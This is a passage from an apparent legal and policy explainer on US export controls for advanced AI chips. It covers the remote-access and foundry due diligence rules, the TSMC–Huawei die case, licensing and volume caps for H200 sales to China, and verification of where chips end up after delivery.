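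Morrison Foerster says that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. That status matters because if the original delivery of the chips was illegal, the seller could face a penalty, and General Prohibition Ten could stop the operator from using or servicing the chips.

The older headquarters test gives BIS some basis for arguing that certain deliveries were illegal. It required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. If a server builder supplied 2,000 chips for a cluster that only one Chinese company would use, BIS could argue that the chips were for that company, even though a Malaysian firm owned them.

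But BIS's record supports the operators. The example in the older regulation was a Chinese cloud provider, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions did not restrict renting. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which would not have been needed if those controls already covered ordinary renting. An operator with many customers, some of them Chinese, has a strong defence. One that built a data center to order for a single Chinese company has more reason to take legal advice before saying anything to BIS.

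### Who wrote the rule

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting and wrote it themselves. Agencies do not usually announce this about their own regulations. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

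The statement probably does not affect the rule's validity, because BIS issued it under its own authority and other departments often help to shape export controls. But the statement may affect how well the rule works, because BIS has to interpret the threshold, answer questions about linked data centers and decide on licences using a text that it says others wrote. BIS did not explain in the announcement whether it disagreed with the rule or was only giving others credit for it.

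### Whether the threshold is in the right place

The rule has support in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called it "an important step" in keeping chips out of hostile hands. Whether it closes the loophole depends partly on what a company can do with 757 H100s.

A Chinese company could train a capable model on 757 H100s without its data center ever needing a licence under section 744.24. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Running continuously, 757 H100s would provide that many hours in about five months. The total excludes earlier experiments, and leading models have since come to need more computing power.

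For a cloud business, though, the threshold is low. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual licence, more than twice the amount that a data center can now provide to Chinese customers. Because the threshold is fixed, it will also cover smaller installations as chips improve. Nvidia's published figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, imply a TPP of at least 140,000 per chip, so it would take at most 86 chips to exceed the threshold, and Nvidia puts 72 in a single rack.

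A threshold at this level makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training large models in one place. It is less effective at stopping them from running existing models. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have about 120 million TPP in total, with no operator over the limit. Training one model across all ten sites would be slow and difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results. The developer could still easily use them to answer users' questions, since each site could work alone. BIS could respond by counting all of a customer's rented capacity, but no single operator can see what the others have provided.

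Renters can also use false identities to get around the rule, just as buyers can. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats could persuade governments to investigate shell companies that rent chips for Chinese users, but carrying them out could also punish a country's honest data centers for what a few others did.

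The simplest alternative is to rent in the United States. A server that an American cloud company buys and keeps in Virginia is never exported, so section 744.24 does not apply to it. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations have let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil. Officials have more control there, since they can subpoena the cloud company's records and order it to stop renting to a customer. But without a customer identification rule, they may not know whom to look for. A model trained in Virginia is also as useful to its owner as one trained in Malaysia. A Chinese developer that loses its Malaysian cluster in February could therefore look for another in Virginia, and the American provider would not need a licence under the new rule.

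## Making and packaging chips for outside designers

A company that can't buy or rent the chips it wants can design its own and pay another company to make them. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send a design file to a foundry such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. A packager then cuts the wafers into dies and seals one or more of them, sometimes with memory, into a finished chip. The EAR calls the foundry a "front-end fabricator" and the outside packager an "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company.

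When a foundry makes a new chip, the only datasheet comes from the customer, whereas a server builder can look up an H100's performance on Nvidia's datasheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in January 2025 that contracts can forbid foundries from analysing a design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file even when they can. A customer can also send the dies to another company for packaging, which can combine several lower-performance dies into one chip above the control threshold.

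In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also cross the export-control threshold, and foundries had little evidence about those chips beyond the customer's word.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Huawei is on the Entity List, and a special foreign direct product rule restricts foundries from making chips for it. The die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency equipment maker Bitmain, had ordered from TSMC. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a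 detailed report to prove it, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which the US government blacklisted in January 2025, according to Verdict.

TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the matching dies (TelecomLead, *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*), more than 20 times CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The comparison is inexact because an Ascend 910B is much less powerful than an H100, and Huawei still had to obtain memory and package the dies. Even so, one foundry customer may have supplied China with more computing power than all of that year's smugglers. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C (Bloomberg, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025), which suggests that Huawei had stockpiled them.

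The Commerce Department has been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 two unnamed sources told Reuters that a settlement could cost TSMC $1 billion or more. Cao (2025) added in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how and when the matter would end. No outcome seems to have become public since.

Nobody has publicly established how the dies reached Huawei. Representative John Moolenaar calls Sophgo a Huawei front company in a letter excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Commerce may not need to prove that, because if the die itself was above the threshold, TSMC needed a licence to send it to Sophgo in China, whoever used it afterwards.

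### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, published on 16 January 2025. The rule covers logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packager that exports such a chip must presume that it is in the stronger tier, 3A090.a, and meant for data centers. The rule therefore initially treats a phone processor of this kind as a controlled AI chip. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, which can overcome it in three ways.

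One is a datasheet or other statement of the chip's total processing performance and performance density from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS's list of approved designers began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. A designer can be "authorised" without being on the list, but it must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which contain US partners, and have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

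Authorised status was due to become temporary after 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official quoted by S&P Global, said this preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. From January 2027 such a designer will have to apply for approval, and its authorised status will end 180 days after it applies. On a literal reading, a designer that applied on 1 July 2026 would get no temporary status, because its 180 days end on 28 December.

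The other two ways depend on counting transistors. The foundry can do the final packaging itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished chip is below a set limit. Alternatively, a packager on BIS's approved list can do the packaging and make the same statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits:

| Year in which the export is completed | Chip with high-bandwidth memory | Chip without it |
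|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS probably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to continue through 2028, but the text mentions only exports completed "in 2027". To estimate the transistor count, a firm multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. This usually overestimates the count. If the result is close to the limit, the firm can get a better estimate by running standard design software on the design file.

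The H100 gives some reason to doubt BIS's view that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. It has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the stronger tier's threshold of 4,800. Such a chip would still legally be a 3A090.a item, but the presumption meant to alert the foundry would no longer apply.

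The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it makes for authorised designers. For each designer, the report includes contact details, the products and quantities sold, and a vetting form. Questions on the form include whether the designer appears to be a legitimate business, whether it matches an entry on a restricted-party list, and whether anyone is overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Reports are due a month after each quarter ends, so the report for August to October is due by 30 November.

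### A rule without a licence requirement

The presumption put a chip into 3A090.a, but it was the AI Diffusion Rule that required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, it became unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to ship a chip presumed to be 3A090.a to a country such as Malaysia.

According to the Miami Herald, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS in June 2026 to deal with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July that non-enforcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work. She also noted that BIS first posted its June questions and answers on Chinese-owned buyers under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently short for foundry due diligence, although the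 document did not discuss foundries. BIS later changed the name.

In an August letter, Moolenaar pressed BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. Alper of Reuters took the letter as a sign that Republicans were also growing worried about the administration's approach. The senators and Moolenaar had found a gap in the text, but neither Warren's letter nor the published part of Moolenaar's identifies a shipment that went through it. Moolenaar wrote that many in the industry already acted as though the licence requirement applied. TSMC had good reason to do so because it was under investigation.

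### What changed in November 2026

The remote-access rule removed some of this doubt by ending the worldwide licence requirement. A 3A090.a chip now needs a licence only if its destination, buyer or use requires one. The rule also made the presumption harder to overcome.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, gives the most detailed account of the change. A transistor count, whether by the foundry or an approved packager, no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, that BIS has just added to its licence requirement. These designers can now rely only on approved or authorised status.

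The effect on Chinese designers looks severe. The January 2025 rule let a foundry make a smaller chip for a Chinese company without a licence, as long as a trusted firm outside China packaged it and counted its transistors. Companies with a parent in a D:5 country cannot join the approved list or qualify as authorised. If 이's account is complete, a foundry now has to treat every advanced logic chip it makes for a Chinese company, including processors for phones and cars, as a controlled AI chip.

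BIS kept a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, Morrison Foerster notes. It lets firms send controlled chips to private companies that will develop, produce or store them, provided those companies are outside Macau and the D:5 countries and have no parent based there. TSMC could use it, for instance, to send Nvidia dies to a packager in Malaysia without the licence it would otherwise need. Under the January 2025 terms, the exception covers 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorised company designed them.

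### One chip from Singapore

Suppose a small, locally owned company in Singapore designs a 5-nanometre chip that recognises objects in security camera footage. The chip performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 800, half the minimum for either controlled tier. It has one die of 180 square millimetres and no high-bandwidth memory. If the process can fit 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, the count is:

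180 × 138 million = 24.84 billion

Before 19 November 2026, TSMC had to presume this was a 3A090.a chip because it was made on a 5-nanometre process. The designer was not on the approved list, and it could not be authorised because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. But TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and ship it to Singapore without a licence under the chip controls. An approved packager could have done the same. If the designer had put two of these dies in one package, the package would have had 49.68 billion transistors and the presumption would still have applied.

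Now the transistor count of 24.84 billion does not help, because the designer is in Singapore. Unless BIS approves the designer, TSMC has to treat the camera chip as a 3A090.a item and get a licence to send it to Singapore. The manufacturing exception does not help either, since it also depends on the designer's status.

Once the chips arrive, the Singapore company can classify them by their actual performance, because the presumption does not apply to designers. It can sell them as ordinary camera parts even though TSMC must treat them as controlled data center processors. If TSMC shipped the finished chips straight to a camera factory in Japan, the presumption alone might not create a licence requirement, now that the worldwide requirement has gone. The designer should check this with BIS before arranging such deliveries, because the rule is meant to let the government examine designers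 like this one.

### The cost to small designers

According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count. Designers in the affected places can apply for approval, ask the foundry to seek a licence, or return to an older process, which makes the chip slower and increases its power use. An application covers ownership, record-keeping and compliance, and a committee of several agencies may want to inspect the site. BIS has described applicants as designers that plan to make 3A090.a chips. That description does not fit a camera company well, but the eligibility terms require only that an applicant has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. A refusal creates no new licence requirement and does not rule out later approval.

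Foundries and packagers could also lose business because of the change. Six of the 24 packagers on the approved list are South Korean, including Samsung, and their attestations no longer help customers in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. By one account, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from using a front company in Southeast Asia to divide an AI processor into chips that each fall below the limit. BIS also observed in 2025 that Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so stricter treatment of designers elsewhere affects a small part of the business.

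A lower transistor limit would have been a poor alternative because it could not separate small AI chips from phone chips. At the H100's performance per transistor, a chip needs only about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in the stronger tier, and a modern phone processor has more than that. BIS therefore has a reasonable case for vetting the designer instead. That case would be stronger if BIS offered small companies a quick decision, but it does not promise one under either the approval procedure or the licence procedure.

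### The legal risk of using Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and warned that companies using them could be breaking US law. The accompanying press release said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the export controls. BIS soon removed those words but kept the legal argument.

BIS thinks production of the chips probably depended on US software, technology or equipment, which would bring them under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its design to the foundry, and the foundry would have needed one to send back the chips. BIS presumes that nobody obtained these licences. If so, anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services the chips breaches General Prohibition Ten. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it harder for buyers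 to claim ignorance.

A company offered such chips should therefore ask the supplier for proof that BIS licensed both steps. The guidance makes an allowance for firms that obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart, the kind of work that exposed the TSMC dies.

BIS has the strongest evidence on Ascend processors that contain those TSMC dies, because TSMC's plants use US technology and Huawei was already on the Entity List. For dies made in China, it relies more on a presumption about the factory's equipment. Enforcement is also harder against a user with no American business, although BIS could add that user to the Entity List. Multinationals face pressure from China too. Its Commerce Ministry warned on 21 May 2025 that anyone who helped carry out the US measure could be violating Chinese law against foreign sanctions, so a company should take advice on both countries' laws before removing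 Ascend chips from a data center in China.

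## Obtaining a licence and meeting its conditions

A Thai cloud company that wants 100 H100s, a foundry that wants to send a camera chip to Singapore and a data center with too many Chinese tenants all need permission from BIS. Their chances of getting it depend largely on the review policy for the item, the destination and the parties.

### How an application moves

The exporter, or whoever makes the reexport or transfer, applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. The applicant names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the company receiving the goods and the end user, and gives the items' classification, quantity, value and intended use. A seller that has already checked its customer will have most of the supporting evidence.

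BIS shares the decision with other departments. Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, gives BIS nine days to check an application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department takes up the case. A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, excluding time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant or for a check on the foreign buyer.

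If BIS intends to refuse an application, it explains why and gives the applicant 20 days to respond. It can also return an application without making a decision. A licence normally lasts four years and covers only the parties, quantities and uses it names. A buyer with a licence for 250 servers in Bangkok cannot pass 50 of them to another company without further permission.

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the risks of the particular sale without assuming an answer. Firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default, so BIS expected 100 more applications a year when it relaxed its policy on certain chips for China in January 2026.

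### How long decisions take

In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took just over a month on average to process an application. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck and that one official considered the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The applications covered many kinds of goods, so the Reuters report does not show how long a chip licence took.

Most of the public evidence for 2026 concerns Nvidia's H200, and some of it suggests haste. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. Yet in July, six months after the new policy began, he told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting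 imports, so the small number of shipments does not show that BIS was slow.

There seems to be no recent public figure for the average time BIS takes to process a chip licence application. BIS will receive more applications because of the five countries added in November, and a seller to Malaysia or Thailand should have a contract that allows for a wait of several months.

### Which chips qualify for China

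President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule (Federal Register, 2026) moves a chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large model because the processor has to keep reading the model's weights.

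| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out on 15 January 2026.

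The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. A Chinese company therefore gets different treatment depending on the route and the address:

| Delivery to a Chinese company | Review policy |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to Shanghai | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| H200s from Taiwan directly to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
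| H200s from the United States to its data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| B200s from the United States to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |

The company has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, which may seem odd because American officials could probably inspect them more easily in Malaysia. But routing the chips through the US lets the government have them tested and collect a tariff before they leave.

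### Supply and testing

An applicant must certify that it meets a list of conditions and supply the evidence, or promise to provide the certification before export. Otherwise, the application again faces a presumption of denial.

The seller must show that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use in the United States. This requirement covers all of the seller's "advanced-node" chips, so Nvidia would have to consider American customers waiting for its newest chips as well as those waiting for H200s. The seller must also certify that the exports will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. Both promises are hard to verify when a foundry is full. The rule allows for "normal lead times", which gives a seller some room to argue that a long wait is ordinary.

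An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States, but it can choose a sample of the chips to test. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal. It confirms that the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the application states. In a press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), BIS said the tests would verify "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities and functions. The tests cannot show who will use the chips.

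BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter that relied on that laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until it names another.

### The volume cap

A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Suppose US customers have received 1,000,000 H200s since the chip went on sale. The seller can then send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If it has already sent 400,000, a new application can cover up to 100,000 more. If US shipments later reach 1,200,000, the cap rises to 600,000.

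BIS describes the cap in two ways. The introduction to the rule counts products shipped, while the regulation itself counts aggregate TPP. For identical chips the results agree:

1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP shipped in the United States

15.832 billion ÷ 2 = 7.916 billion TPP for China, or 500,000 H200s

The results could differ if the seller made a version for China with half the performance. Under the TPP count, the same 7.916 billion would cover 1,000,000 of the slower chips. But the regulation compares sales of "the same" product, which it identifies by technical specifications, so BIS would probably treat the slower version as a separate product with its own US sales. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would then have a cap of zero, because the cap is half of US sales. This gives a maker a reason to sell China an existing American product rather than a chip designed for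 that market, like Nvidia's H20.

The cap for China also depends on demand for the H200, an ageing chip, and will stop growing once American customers stop buying it. BIS does not explain how a server builder should account for chips that other exporters have sent, and only Nvidia is likely to know the US total.

### Who may use the chips in China

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no listed or military party will have remote access to them. It must also describe the recipient's physical security and customer screening procedures. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the recipient is a Chinese cloud provider, the US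 government will therefore learn who most of its customers for these chips will be.

A recipient that rents out computing power also must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS approves. Alibaba rents out computing power and lets anyone download the weights of many of its own models. Read literally, the condition would bar it from doing this with a model it trained on licensed H200s. The rule does not address open-weight models, so a seller should clarify with BIS how the condition applies to them before promising that a customer will comply.

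BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each, which is too little time for any seller to assemble this evidence.

### The policy in December 2026

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gave the first detailed picture of BIS's decisions. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26 percent. That share is not a true approval rate, because some requests may still have been pending and several sellers may have applied to supply the same customer. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to use possible smuggling fronts for some sales, but a press release cannot prove this.

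The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are Baidu and BYD, two other approved buyers. The department added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences. The list mainly affects defence contracts and does not by itself bar exports, so these approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. But they show that one department can regard a company as linked to China's military while another licenses chip exports to it.

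A buyer in China needs a Chinese import licence as well as an American licence. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that China issues these import licences case by case and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James understood the allowance to be up to 100,000 chips per company, which does not match the committee's figure for Tencent. The requirement to keep chips abroad also conflicts with US policy. BIS presumes denial for deliveries to a Chinese company's foreign data centers, so a buyer with a licence for Shanghai cannot simply have the servers sent to Malaysia.

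The January policy still appears to be in force in early December, since Morrison Foerster lists no change to it among the main changes in the remote-access rule. Sellers can therefore still apply for licences to sell chips to China. But Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips there, as Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and the largest supplier no longer plans to make these sales.

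### The government's share of the sales

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two less powerful chips, the H20 and the MI308, in China. In return, they would receive licences for sales that the government had blocked in April. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

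For the H200, the government sought 25 percent through a tariff. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes how the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect it. The legal basis is a January 2026 proclamation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for uses such as American data centres. BIS's licensing rule does not mention the payment, but it gives favourable treatment only to chips exported from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country first to qualify.

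The 15 percent share applies to revenue, while the 25 percent tariff applies to customs value. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000. The revenue share is $4,500. The tariff is $7,500 if the customs value is also $30,000, but $5,000 if the importer can properly declare a value of $20,000.

Critics argue that both arrangements are export taxes. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says this clause may be relevant, depending on the facts. The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. It struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods in 1996 and a harbour charge on exports in 1998, the latter because the charge depended on the cargo's value and did not match the cost of the services.

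The 15 percent arrangement is hard to defend against this objection because the government was taking a percentage of export revenue. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The government's best answer is that the companies agreed to pay and had no right to export the chips anyway. Accepting that argument would let officials sell exceptions to any export control, and a court might well decide that a company's consent cannot give the government a power the Constitution withholds.

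The tariff has a stronger legal basis, since the Constitution allows duties on imports and Congress delegated some of that power to the President. A challenger would reply that the chips enter the United States only because BIS's licensing policy routes them through it on their way to China. The outcome would depend on whether judges looked at the form of the charge or its purpose. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement, and the companies best placed to sue were those receiving the licences.

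### Approving a data center once

A foreign data center that buys chips regularly could need a licence for each order. In October 2024, BIS created an alternative, the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which it approves the operator in advance. Suppliers can then, without separate licences, send the operator advanced chips and most other controlled items a data center needs (Federal Register, 2024). The programme is open to operators in places where the stronger tier of chips requires a licence, except D:5 countries.

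Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State examine each operator that applies. The operator lists its current and potential customers, unless the law prevents it, and describes any ties to parties on US restricted lists. It explains who can enter the building or log in to the machines, how it monitors activity, and how much computing power each use will need. It also submits plans for cybersecurity, vetting staff, handling incidents and keeping prohibited vendors out of its supply chain. Its government must assure the United States that the technology will be safe, so even a well-run company's application can fail if its government won't give those assurances.

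An approved operator must accept visits from US officials. Its approval letter may also bar access for certain people or limit the computing power it provides to customers of concern. Under the programme, it can move chips between its own approved sites but cannot transfer them to another company in the same country. The operator and any company that reexports chips to it must report to BIS twice a year. Before the first shipment, the supplier must get written certification from the operator stating how the operator will use the chips and that it will follow the terms.

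No data center appears to have received this status. Three months after the programme began, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced it with two new versions, and later sales to Gulf states went ahead through government agreements and individual licences. The programme ought to be more useful now that exports to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries need licences. But an operator should first ask BIS what remains of the programme since the rule was rescinded, and which form of application BIS will accept.

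BIS could also withdraw its approval later. Samsung and SK Hynix had long relied on the general version of the programme to supply their memory chip plants in China, but in August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year. A data center's lenders would have to consider the risk that it could lose its status too.

### Serving American buyers first

Some members of Congress want to give American customers priority by law. The GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would require a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that US buyers had the first chance to buy them. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December. Congress does not appear to have enacted it since, and any version still pending will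 lapse on 3 January 2027.

Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve others. Microsoft, a large buyer of chips that stood to benefit, supported it. The January rule already sets a similar condition for China by requiring sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders. The main difference is that BIS can remove its condition without Congress's approval.

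A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require licences for certain chips and let Congress block individual sales, much as it can with arms sales. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the bill in January 2026, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House. The margin shows that concern about the sales extended well beyond the Democrats. This bill also does not appear to have become law.

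### Dependence or lost advantage

The case for selling American chips to China is that Chinese developers who use them will remain dependent on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick that sales of less powerful chips would discourage China from developing its own, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, so they have to rewrite and retest those programs if they move to Huawei's chips. If Chinese companies had to make that move, their money and engineering work would improve Huawei's products.

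The objection is that the buyer gets the computing power immediately, while any benefit from dependence comes later, if at all. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) warned of "potentially millions" of chips that were generations ahead of what China could make. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that even small sales pose a serious risk. The 879,868 approved chips are more than six times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s, they would have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, nearly 200 times what an overseas data center can rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

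China's behaviour weakens the argument that chip sales will keep it dependent on American suppliers. Its government can use import licences to let in the chips its developers most need while reserving much of the market for Chinese suppliers. James reported that domestic chips had already taken over the market by the time the H200s arrived. The American conditions also discourage dependence. A 25 percent tariff makes an H200 less competitive with a Huawei chip, and a Chinese cloud provider may prefer a supplier that does not require it to give Washington a list of its customers.

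There is little sign that Chinese firms have cut back on developing their own chips in response to the sales, which weakens the argument for the sales. It is much more certain that each delivered chip adds to China's computing power. On this evidence the critics have the better case, although China's import limits mean that far fewer chips may be delivered than BIS approved.

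## Tracking chips after delivery

A customer check covers the buyer only up to the day the chips ship, and the servers can be moved on afterwards, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

A supplier can't be sure from its sales records where its chips are. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, 18 percent of its revenue, but less than 2 percent of revenue came from goods shipped there. The law also gives suppliers little reason to check. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, chip makers and server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor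 resells the chips, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them.

### Visits, audits and records

The most direct method is to inspect the chips in person, and BIS calls these visits end-use checks. In recent years it has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, with a single officer in Singapore covering most of Southeast Asia. BIS has reported more than 1,000 checks a year, some by agents who travel from the United States, but these cover every kind of controlled goods. It does not appear to publish a separate count for AI chips.

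Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the 2,000 chips at a site are missing, a random sample of 20 serial numbers will include at least one missing chip about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 18 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect large-scale removal of servers, but it will often miss small thefts.

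Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be at the site. BIS's export records show what a site has received over time, but the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory of what remains. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, which also involved dummy servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone present, make sure the machines work, and look for tampered labels. The strongest test is to verify a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, which a fake label can't reproduce.

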